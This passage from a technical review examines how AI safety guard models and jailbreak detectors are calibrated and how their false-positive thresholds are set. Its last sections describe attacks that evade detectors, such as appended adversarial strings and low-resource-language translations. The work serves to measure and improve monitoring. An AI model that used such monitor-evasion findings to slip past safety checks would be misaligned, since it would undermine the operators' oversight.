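Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurement of guard models' calibration, testing nine open models, none of them their own, on twelve public datasets. They left out commercial moderation services, whose scores they did not think could simply be treated as probabilities. For the six models that could judge prompts, mean ECE ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (the original Llama Guard). For responses, which all nine models could judge, it ranged from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% (a classifier from the HarmBench project).

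The most common calibration problem was overconfidence. On one set of test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%, and many of those verdicts were wrong. MD-Judge and Nvidia's two Aegis guards did not show this pattern. The Llama Guard family's errors were mostly harmful prompts that the models failed to flag. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the harmful prompts in that set and flagged 4.4% of the benign ones, so its harm scores were too low more often than too high.

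The averages also depend on what the datasets contain. Two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, and on these even a guard that is perfectly calibrated on mixed traffic has a positive ECE. In mixed traffic, 70% of the messages it scores 0.7 are harmful, but in a harmful-only set all of them are, which leaves a gap of 30 points. Guards that readily give high scores therefore do better on harmful-only sets. Without these two sets, WildGuard's mean ECE rises to 18.1%, and the more permissive of the Aegis guards has the lowest, at 15.5%. With or without them, every guard's mean is above 10%, which Liu and colleagues regard as poor calibration.

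Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts from HarmBench. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% there but an ECE of 34.9%, and Llama Guard's ECE reached 69.3%. If every prompt in the set is harmful, as its construction suggests, most of WildGuard's calibration error came from prompts it flagged correctly but with too little confidence. An F1 of 92.8% would then mean that it missed about 13% of the prompts, and even at full confidence those misses account for at most 13 of the 35 points. To account for the rest, the correctly flagged prompts must have had an average score of 0.75 or lower. A threshold of 0.5 catches these prompts, but a strict limit on false positives can require a threshold of 0.99 or higher, which would miss many of them.

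The guards were better calibrated on the responses to these attacks, with ECEs between 12.1% and 30.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change prompts more than they change responses. They split the responses by the chatbot that wrote them, and Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on Llama 2's responses to 49.4% on Solar's. Each of these groups has only 33 to 69 responses, spread over 15 bins, so some of the variation is due to chance.

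A score for a response can also depend heavily on the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, Llama Guard 3 rated them 63% likely to be safe on average after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* reports a similar test with 250 harmless responses, each paired once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. Switching from the safe prompt to the unsafe one raised the average harm score by 0.39 for Qwen3Guard and 0.29 for WildGuard. It barely changed the score of ShieldGemma, which has separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. If a guard's score for a response partly measures the user's request, a polite refusal of a harmful request can score above the threshold.

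### Three ways to rescale the scores

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that leave the guard itself unchanged. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature on the 450 labelled prompts of XSTest and then used it on every other dataset. Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator gives the guard a prompt with no content, here a single space, and treats its answer as the guard's built-in bias. Batch calibration estimates the bias from the guard's average answer over a batch of unlabelled messages. Both methods divide each label's probability by its estimated bias. Once the two results are rescaled to add up to 1, this shifts every logit by the same amount:

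$$z' = z - \ln\frac{P_0(\text{unsafe})}{P_0(\text{safe})}$$

Here $z$ is the logit of the harm score, and $P_0$ is either the guard's output when the input is a space or its average output over the batch. None of the three methods changes the order of the scores.

| Method | Data it needs | Prompts: guards with a lower mean ECE | Responses: guards with a lower mean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | labelled examples | 4 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
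| Contextual calibration | none | 5 of 6 | 2 of 9 |
| Batch calibration | unlabelled messages | 0 of 6 | 5 of 9 |

Temperature scaling was the safest choice, but its benefits were small. On responses, it lowered the mean ECE by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight guards and raised it by 3.1 points for MD-Judge, which had not been overconfident. On prompts, the largest improvement was 2.2 points, for Llama Guard. About 1.6 of those points came from XSTest, the dataset Liu and colleagues had used to fit the temperature.

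Fitting the temperature on similar data helped more. With just 100 labelled examples from the training half of a dataset, Llama Guard's ECE on the test prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, whereas the temperature fitted on XSTest reduced it only to 26.0%. Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 20.5% to 16.4%. These errors are still large, perhaps because correcting a guard's bias toward "safe" requires the offset in Platt scaling, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

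They recommend contextual calibration for prompts, and the means over all seven datasets support this recommendation. But much of the benefit comes from the two datasets without benign prompts. The table compares those means with the means over the five mixed datasets.

| Guard | All seven sets, original | All seven, after contextual calibration | Five mixed sets, original | Five mixed, after contextual calibration |
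|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 25.8% | 19.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.0% | 20.7% | 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 15.4% | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 21.7% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 21.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 24.1% | 18.1% | 33.7% |

On the mixed sets, contextual calibration helped only two of the six guards. With WildGuard, for example, the correction multiplied the odds of harm by 199 for every message, because the guard had given a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. A raw score of 0.01 became 0.67. On the harmful-only sets, the ECE dropped to 0.2% or less, because the guard now scored nearly every message close to 1. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are benign, the ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. A blank message is harmless, so a guard that gives it a high probability of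 being safe may not be biased.

Batch calibration has a related problem, because it treats a low average score as bias even when the average is low because harm is rare. Suppose the average harm score on live traffic is 0.01. The correction then turns a raw score of 0.01 into 0.5, as if half the traffic were harmful. On harmful-only data it lowers scores instead, and WildGuard's ECE on the HarmBench prompts rose from 6.3% to 30.6%. Liu and colleagues also attribute the method's poor results to differences in the share of harmful items. An operator who wants probabilities for the cost-based rule therefore has to label some of the service's own messages.

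### Guards that reason before the verdict

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares one of them, GuardReasoner-VL, with Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, which also reads both text and images. GuardReasoner-VL generates about 238 tokens before its verdict, which took 10 seconds in Na's tests, while ResponseGuard returns a score in 68 milliseconds without generating any text. ResponseGuard compares an internal summary of the conversation with a few learned examples of safe and harmful content, and the score depends on which group is closer.

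ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL were about equally accurate on responses, with average F1 scores of 77.3% and 76.6%. On prompts, GuardReasoner-VL was ahead, 78.7% to 75.9%. ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%, whereas GuardReasoner-VL put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. At an FPR of 1%, GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na does not give ResponseGuard's recall at that FPR, so the two guards cannot be compared there.

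Na notes that *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), by Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, reports the same loss of ranking near strict thresholds in other reasoning models. According to its subtitle, a detector that reasons first is more accurate overall, but it can catch a smaller share of unsafe or hallucinated text at the thresholds that matter most. F1 at a threshold of 0.5 would not reveal this problem, because a harmful item counts the same whether it scores 0.6 or 1.

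The extreme scores follow from how such a guard works. It generates a chain of reasoning $c$ about the message $x$ and then predicts the verdict from both. By the end, the chain has usually reached a conclusion, such as that the user wants to steal passwords, so the verdict is almost certain whichever way it goes. What uncertainty remains lies in which chain the guard happens to write. The probability that an operator needs is the average over all possible chains:

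$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, c)$$

If 70% of the possible chains for a borderline message end in "harmful", the average score is 0.7, but a single chain gives a score near 1 in 70% of cases and near 0 in the other 30%.

An obvious remedy is to sample several chains and average their scores. Na did not test this, but he did sample five chains per item, and two chains for the same item disagreed on the verdict only 2.5% of the time for texts and 7.8% for images. At the text rate, five chains would disagree among themselves on only about 5% or 6% of texts. On the rest, the average would still be at zero or one. Averaging would also multiply the computation needed by a guard that is already slow. It might help with borderline messages, but most ties would remain, including those among benign messages that every chain labels harmful.

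Some ties may come from rounding. Na ran his models in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. If software computes the final score in that format, 0.999 and 0.9999 both round to 1. Storing the difference between the two logits at higher precision would preserve whatever ranking remains. An operator can check for the problem by measuring what fraction of benign messages in the tuning set have the highest score. If that fraction exceeds the false-positive budget, no threshold can flag anything without exceeding the budget.

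Na acknowledges that his comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, since the two guards also differ in their base models and training. He proposes running a fast guard on everything and sending uncertain cases to a slower model or a person. ResponseGuard's error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when the least confident half of its verdicts was excluded. This method can't separate uncertain verdicts from confident ones if nearly all of a guard's scores are zero or one.

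### Guards built for better probabilities

Extreme scores can also have causes other than reasoning. *Safety Reconstructed* describes an experiment that reveals a prompt to a guard piece by piece. When a phrase such as "credit card details" appears, many guards' scores jump from low to nearly 1, even when the rest of the prompt makes the request harmless. The paper's explanation is that a guard trained only to predict a label needs just enough clues to separate the training examples and can ignore the rest of the text.

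The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, reverses the question. A standard guard estimates how likely each label is given the text, whereas LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text is given each label. It is built on a masked diffusion model, a language model trained to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. To score a prompt, LLaDA-Guard hides about 15% of its tokens and predicts them twice, once with the label set to "unsafe" and once with it set to "safe". It repeats this with three random choices of hidden tokens and averages the results. The score is

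$$s = \sigma\bigl(\log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})\bigr)$$

which is the likelihood ratio of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, estimated by the model and converted to a number between 0 and 1. The conversion assumes that half of all messages are harmful, so an operator who applies the cost-based rule still has to correct for the real base rate.

In its developers' tests on seven datasets, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of thirteen guards.

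| Guard | Average ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.085 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.098 |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.104 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8% | 0.113 |

The paper's abstract compares LLaDA-Guard with Qwen3Guard, which makes the improvement look large. The lead over Llama Guard 3 is under one point, although LLaDA-Guard also had a considerably higher F1. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, LLaDA-Guard was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 16.0% compared with 7.1% for Llama Guard 3. When the developers had the same model predict the label directly, as an ordinary guard does, its F1 and AUPRC were lower. They did not report that version's ECE, so it is unclear how much of the better calibration comes from reversing the question.

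Averaging did help LLaDA-Guard, whose ECE on validation data fell when it averaged over more than one random choice of hidden tokens. Each choice tests the text on different words, so the results vary more than a reasoning guard's conclusions do across its chains.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, addressed calibration during training, focusing on guards given a format they weren't trained on, such as the record of an AI agent's actions. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 2% and 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, but between 39% and 49% on three benchmarks with agent records or custom safety policies. Every open guard they tested from other developers had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these three benchmarks. A temperature fitted on chat messages is therefore unlikely to be right for an agent's tool calls.

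They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and agent records, and used them to train the small Qwen3Guard further. One part of the training penalizes confidence that differs from the guard's reliability on other versions of the same case:

$$\lambda_{\text{over}}\max(0,\,c-r-\delta_+)^2 + \lambda_{\text{under}}\max(0,\,r-c-\delta_-)^2$$

Here $c$ is the guard's confidence in its verdict, and $r$ is the average probability that it gives the correct label on the other versions. The two $\delta$ terms allow small gaps between $c$ and $r$ without a penalty. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{over}}$ higher than $\lambda_{\text{under}}$ to penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence.

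| Version of the guard | Average ECE on the three unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Small Qwen3Guard before training | 43.4% |
| Trained without the penalty | 30.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 18.5% |
| Contextual calibration | 15.3% |
| Thermometer, which predicts a suitable temperature | 10.2% |
| Trained with the penalty (UniGuard) | 7.9% |

The penalty made little difference to F1, so the training improved the probabilities without changing many verdicts at the default threshold. On ordinary prompts and responses, the ECE stayed about the same. But the penalty may not suit rare harms, because penalizing overconfidence more heavily tends to pull scores toward 0.5. With a cost-based threshold of 0.01, a benign message whose score moves from 0.005 to 0.02 is wrongly flagged.

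The good results for ResponseGuard, LLaDA-Guard and UniGuard come from their own developers' tests, and such figures can depend heavily on the set-up. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Pham and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.5% for the small Qwen3Guard, while LLaDA-Guard's developers measured 28.8% for the same model. The two teams may have converted the model's output to safe and unsafe in different ways. Messoudi and Mansar's tests of models advertised as calibrated also give reason for caution. A published ECE is a reason to try a guard, but an operator should then measure calibration again on the service's own traffic.

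### The default threshold of 0.5

If scores were probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 would treat a miss and a false flag as equally bad. *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test of guards in seven Southeast Asian languages and English, suggests that 0.5 doesn't have this meaning for some guards. Its creators varied the threshold and found that F1 peaked near 0.1 for both ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3, neither of which they had developed. For Gemma 3, a general chatbot used as a guard without special training, the threshold made little difference, and the model flagged too much at any setting.

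An F1 peak at a threshold of 0.1 is strong evidence that the scores are too low. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item whose probability of harm is $p$ adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is greater than F1/2. With calibrated scores, the best threshold is therefore half the highest F1. On a set that is half harmful, which is roughly true of most of the benchmark's prompts, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, so the peak should be at 0.33 or higher. Llama Guard 3's many misses in the tests by Liu and colleagues also suggest that the scores are too low.

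Comparing guards at 0.5 can therefore be misleading, because a guard with low scores looks worse than it is. Switching to 0.1 isn't a safe fix for an operator, though, because that value gives the best F1 on a benchmark with a large share of harmful items, where false flags lower F1 far less than they do in live traffic. On the service with one harmful exchange in 10,000, the threshold with the best F1 would be much higher.

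The benchmark also includes items labelled "sensitive" because annotators couldn't agree on them, such as some criticism of Thailand's royal family. All three models mostly scored these items as clearly safe or clearly harmful, although a score that reflected the disagreement would fall in the middle. An operator who sends human reviewers only the items scored between 0.3 and 0.7 would therefore send few of the cases on which people disagree.

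Better calibration doesn't make 0.5 a sensible default either. Na also used ResponseGuard to check answers after every sentence and stop them once the score reached 0.5. This stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were finished, but also interrupted 28.5% of benign ones.

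## Whether the false-positive rate in use matches the target

To meet a false-positive budget, a threshold must flag the same share of benign messages in live traffic as it did in the tuning set. The scores don't have to behave like probabilities. The live rate can miss the target because the tuning set is too small or because its messages are unlike the ones the service receives. Collecting more examples from the same source fixes only the first problem. To tell which problem they have, operators can test the threshold on fresh examples from the tuning set's source and then on a sample of live traffic. If the fresh examples give the expected rate and the live traffic doesn't, the tuning set is unrepresentative.

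### The sampling error of an extreme quantile

Suppose the tuning set is a perfectly random sample of the service's own benign traffic. With 10,000 examples and a target of 0.1%, only ten of them score above the threshold, and those ten determine where it goes. The number of examples above a fixed cutoff follows a binomial distribution with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{n\alpha(1-\alpha)} = \sqrt{10{,}000\times 0.001\times 0.999}\approx 3.2$$

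where $n$ is the number of benign examples and $\alpha$ the target. Another sample could easily have had seven or thirteen examples above the same cutoff, so the true FPR typically differs from the target by about a third. The relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so it depends on how many examples lie above the threshold. Cutting it from a third to a tenth takes 100,000 examples at a target of 0.1%, but only 10,000 at a target of 1%.

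*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the exact distribution of a threshold's true FPR. If the threshold flags $k$ of the $n$ tuning examples and no scores are tied, the true FPR follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. For ten flags in 10,000 examples, 95% of the distribution lies between 0.055% and 0.18%, or 550 to 1,840 false flags a day on the service with one million daily exchanges.

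The same guide suggests about 1,000 tuning examples for most purposes, but its calculation is for an error rate of 10%, which puts 100 of those examples beyond the threshold, whereas a rate of 0.1% puts only one there. If an operator sets the threshold just above the highest of 1,000 benign scores, the true false-positive rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%.

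Checking a finished threshold takes just as much data. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 benign messages with no false flags, because at a true FPR of 0.1% the chance of seeing none falls below 5% at 2,995 messages. A developer who reports no false positives on 500 prompts has shown only that the rate is below about 0.6%, at the same confidence level.

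### A threshold with a safety margin

The plain quantile rule gives an FPR above its target about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this with simulated data in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 datasets from two known normal distributions, one for each class, and in each dataset chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the benign points. Since they knew the distributions, they could calculate each threshold's true FPR, and only about half were below 5%. Averaging the error over five subsets of the data, as in cross-validation, did not help.

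Their remedy uses order statistics, which are simply the benign scores sorted by size. The operator takes benign examples that played no part in training the classifier, sorts their scores and considers a threshold that flags the top $k$ of them. The probability that this threshold's true FPR exceeds $\alpha$ is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

which is the binomial sum that Learn-then-Test applied to missed harmful items. The operator then uses the largest $k$ for which the sum is no more than the tolerated chance of error $\delta$. For 10,000 examples, a target of 0.1% and a $\delta$ of 5%, the answer is four flags instead of ten.

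The rule also gives a minimum sample size. Even a threshold above every benign score in the sample is safe enough only if $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence, the rule requires at least 299 examples for a false-positive rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer, it returns no threshold.

The margin reduces detection. With four flags allowed in 10,000 examples, the true FPR averages 0.05%, half the 0.1% target. For the hypothetical equal-variance detector with an AUROC of 0.95, going from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers the TPR from 22% to 17%. A larger tuning set shrinks the margin. With 100,000 examples, the rule allows 83 flags and the true FPR averages 0.084%.

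Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, offer a method that avoids the minimum sample size, for use in fields such as rare diseases. It assumes that the data in each class follow a normal distribution and calculates the threshold from a formula, so it needs no examples in the tail. That assumption suits guard models poorly, because many of them produce scores clustered near 0 and 1. An operator who fits a smooth curve to 500 benign scores and reads off the 99.9th percentile is relying on the curve's shape in a region with no data to check it.

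An operator who picked a target of 0.1% because it is a round number loses little if the true rate is 0.13%. A safety margin matters more to an operator who has promised a customer or regulator that the rate will stay below a stated limit.

### Exchangeability and conformal thresholds

The order-statistic rule assumes that the benign examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the live traffic. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching error guarantees to any model's scores, requires only exchangeability, which is a slightly weaker condition. Exchangeability means that the tuning messages and the next benign message would be equally probable in any order. The new message's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, and the chance that it lands among the top $k+1$ is $(k+1)/(n+1)$, however good or bad the classifier is.

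Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use the standard form of this argument, the conformal p-value:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Here $s_i$ are the benign tuning scores, and $\#$ counts how many are at least as high as the new message's score $s(x)$. The software flags the message if $p(x)\le\alpha$. A $p(x)$ of 0.001 means only that hardly any benign tuning messages scored as high as the new message. It is not the probability that the message is harmful or harmless.

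With 10,000 tuning examples and a target of 0.1%, the conformal threshold flags nine of the examples, one fewer than the plain rule. The table compares the rules, assuming no ties.

| Rule | Condition on $k$ | Tuning flags allowed | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | $k/n\le\alpha$ | 10 | 0.11% | 58% |
| Conformal | $(k+1)/(n+1)\le\alpha$ | 9 | 0.10% | 46% |
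| Neyman-Pearson, 95% confidence | binomial sum $\le 5\%$ | 4 | 0.05% | 3% |

The conformal guarantee therefore concerns an average over all the tuning sets the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one, and any error it introduces into the threshold doesn't average out over a million messages, because the same threshold applies to all of them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same point about p-values: if the tuning scores happen to be low, the p-values of all later messages tend to be too small. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows in a simulation that with 100 tuning examples the average is no longer a useful guide to the error rate an operator will get.

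Both kinds of guarantee work for whole conversations. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, scored conversations with Llama Guard after every turn and raised an alarm the first time the probability of "safe" fell below a threshold. They counted each safe conversation with an alarm as one error. They tried two rules for setting the threshold, a conformal rule that controls the average false-alarm rate and a stricter rule whose guarantee holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of tuning sets. Both kept false alarms within the target on conversations from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset, though Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe ones. The tuning and test conversations came from the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't test whether the threshold would keep false alarms within the target on other data.

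The guarantees also assume that the operator fixes the rule before looking at the results. An operator who instead compares many thresholds on the same data and then picks one can use the method in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), which gives an upper limit on the FPR that holds for all thresholds at once.

Bista and colleagues compared conformal and ordinary thresholds on phishing and spam emails. They set the ordinary thresholds on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails and the conformal ones on a separate set of 2,000, both with a target false-positive rate of 1%.

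| Classifier | Distinct scores | FPR, ordinary | FPR, conformal | Recall, ordinary | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The overshoot for Claude is far too large to be explained by small samples. If the threshold's true FPR was 4%, it should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 validation emails, and a rule that allowed at most 1% would have accepted no more than 17. Ties are the more likely cause. Claude gave only 11 different scores, so an operator who sets the threshold at the 99th percentile and flags everything at or above it flags every email with that score. The conformal p-value avoids this because it counts tied examples as scoring at least as high as the new message. An operator can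 get the same protection from the ordinary rule by counting how many tuning examples the final threshold flags.

Ties also explain why the conformal threshold reduced GPT-4o's recall so much, since the next available score was much stricter than necessary. Breaking ties at random raised its recall to 80.0%, but then 17.2% of decisions on the test emails depended on a random draw, which would be hard to justify to a user whose message was blocked.

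### Tuning examples unlike the traffic

Sampling error is small compared with the error from calibrating on unrepresentative examples. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* demonstrates this cleanly because both of its benign sets are conversations with real users. The thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. With 100 examples above each threshold, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

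The two sets went through the same filters but differ in other ways. English prompts make up 46% of WildChat and 79% of LMSYS, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain redaction markers in place of personal information. Thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. The choice of set also affected how many harmful requests Qwen3Guard missed. Of 344 that the chatbot refused when blunt but answered when softly worded, it missed 245 with its WildChat threshold and 330 with its LMSYS threshold.

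A mismatch doesn't always produce too many false flags. Anthropic's classifiers, tuned to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, refused less than that in production.

The amount by which a mismatch between tuning and live messages can raise the false-positive rate has a mathematical limit, but the limit is too loose to help. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between benign tuning messages and benign live messages, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of messages. Bista and colleagues note that the conformal guarantee then weakens from $\alpha$ to $\alpha+\varepsilon$. Even a slight mismatch can therefore push the rate well above a small target. If 1% of benign live messages are of a kind missing from the tuning set, and the classifier flags all of them, a target of 0.1% becomes an actual rate of about 1.1%.

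The differences needn't involve new kinds of message. If $w_g$ is the share of benign traffic that belongs to group $g$, the overall rate is

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_g w_g\,\text{FPR}_g$$

Suppose the threshold flags 10% of harmless chemistry questions and 0.05% of other harmless messages. If chemistry makes up 0.5% of the tuning set, the FPR there is 0.1%. On a service for students where chemistry makes up 2% of messages, the same threshold has an FPR of 0.25%, even though the rate within each group is unchanged.

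An operator who knows the live shares can correct for this by giving each chemistry example four times the weight when setting the threshold. But reweighting makes the estimate sensitive to sampling error in small groups. In a tuning set of 10,000, only 50 examples are about chemistry, and the threshold flags five of them. After reweighting, those five account for four-fifths of the estimated false flags. Reweighting also can't correct for a group that is absent from the tuning set.

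The way an operator confirms that messages are benign can also distort the sample. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed examples come from messages that a system cleared automatically, an analyst reviewed or a customer vouched for, none of which is a random selection. The worst choice would be to keep only the messages that the present classifier let through. That removes the highest-scoring benign messages, which determine the threshold, so the operator sets it too low.

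Bista and colleagues' conformal thresholds sometimes exceeded the target false-positive rate when tested on legitimate emails from a different source. BERT's threshold, set on one company's emails, flagged 2.1% of the emails in another collection, about twice the target. Claude's rate stayed below 1% whichever of the two collections was used to set the threshold. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for methods that filter false claims out of a chatbot's answers. Their guarantee often failed when the tuning data came from a different distribution, and scores that had seemed robust with one model were not with another. An operator therefore can't assume that a threshold will carry over to new data because a different classifier's threshold did.

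### Curated prompts against real ones

The most detailed study of this problem for jailbreak detection is by Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a chatbot's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with a stored bank of benign and malicious prompts.
- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would change in response to it, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
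- HiddenDetect looks in the model's hidden states for signs of refusal.
- A linear probe gets its weights from training on MTK's bank of prompts.

They used perplexity as a baseline, calculated over short stretches of the prompt. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. They tested every detector on four open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna) and on twelve families of published jailbreaks.

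They first set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR for Llama 2 stayed close to 5%. They then applied the thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
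| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity baseline | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's false-positive rate was between 2.3 and 5.4 times the target. On WildChat, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model, all except HiddenDetect on Mistral. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few mislabelled attacks do not explain the high rates.

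Some of this could be bad luck, because the tuning set has only 200 prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if Dolly and the real prompts were exchangeable, a measured rate would exceed about 9% only one time in 20. In the table, 16 of the 20 rates are above 9%. They also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, and the resulting FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Only the source of the examples changed, so this control separates the effect of the source from that of the small sample well.

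Dolly was an especially bad choice for tuning the thresholds of MTK and the linear probe, because 300 of the 800 benign prompts in their reference bank also came from it. New Dolly prompts resembled those in the bank and got low scores, which pulled the threshold down. This overlap can't fully explain the excess false positives, since the perplexity baseline uses no reference bank and also exceeded the target rate on all four models. Still, tuning examples need to be different in kind from the reference prompts, not just worded differently.

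Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but still not exactly. That fits the result for WildChat and LMSYS, where changing the source multiplied the FPR by two to three and a half. Conversations from another chatbot are a better starting point than instructions written for a dataset, but they don't replace a sample of the service's own traffic.

### Detection after resetting the threshold

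When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts instead, false-positive rates on new ToxicChat prompts came close to 5%, but detection fell. MTK's average TPR over the twelve attack families dropped from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. GradSafe's fell from 75.4% to 35.0% on Mistral. Much of the apparent detection had come from thresholds that also flagged a large share of harmless prompts. An evaluation that measures detection on attacks and false positives on curated instructions would not have shown this.

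Results vary widely between the families behind these averages. Attacks in one family add a machine-optimized string of characters to a harmful request. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for these attacks but caught only 11.4% of them at an FPR of 5.4%. A detector with the same AUROC and equally spread benign and harmful scores would have caught about 73% at that FPR. MTK's scores for these attacks were bunched just below the threshold, and when Tehabsim and colleagues lowered it until the FPR was 7.6%, the TPR rose to 100%.

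On a test set of 500 benign prompts, a false-positive rate of 5.4% means 27 false flags and a rate of 7.6% means 38. Sampling error alone could move the threshold across that gap if the tuning set were small. With 200 examples, a threshold meant for 5% can easily have a true FPR anywhere between 3% and 8%. Two operators with the same detector and the same kind of benign data might therefore differ by only a few false flags per hundred prompts, while one catches nearly all the attacks in this attack family and the other catches very few.

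The failure was more complete on Llama 3, where the AUROC was 0.918 but the TPR was 0.2%. The published attack prompts all contained the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new ones with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. With the added string removed, MTK caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the string was preventing it from detecting requests it could otherwise catch.

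Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%. Without the attacks that add strings, nine combinations still had such a family, and in eight of them it consisted of requests translated into a language with little training data.

A budget of 1% exposed a wider gap. The table gives the range over the four models, with TPR averaged over the twelve families.

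| Detector | AUROC | TPR at the 5% budget | TPR at the 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912 to 0.962 | 55.4% to 74.2% | 12.5% to 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.881 to 0.950 | 40.3% to 70.5% | 18.8% to 41.6% |
| GradSafe | 0.786 to 0.947 | 35.0% to 69.7% | 17.8% to 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 to 0.930 | 8.5% to 52.9% | 0.8% to 26.8% |
| Perplexity baseline | 0.521 to 0.595 | 12.1% to 25.2% | 8.5% to 17.1% |

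No detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had the highest AUROC on Llama 3, 0.962, but caught 17.4% of attacks there. The perplexity baseline performed poorly on average but caught every attack with an added string on three of the four models, because such strings are improbable text. It could complement a detector that misses these attacks, provided their combined false-positive rate stays within the budget.

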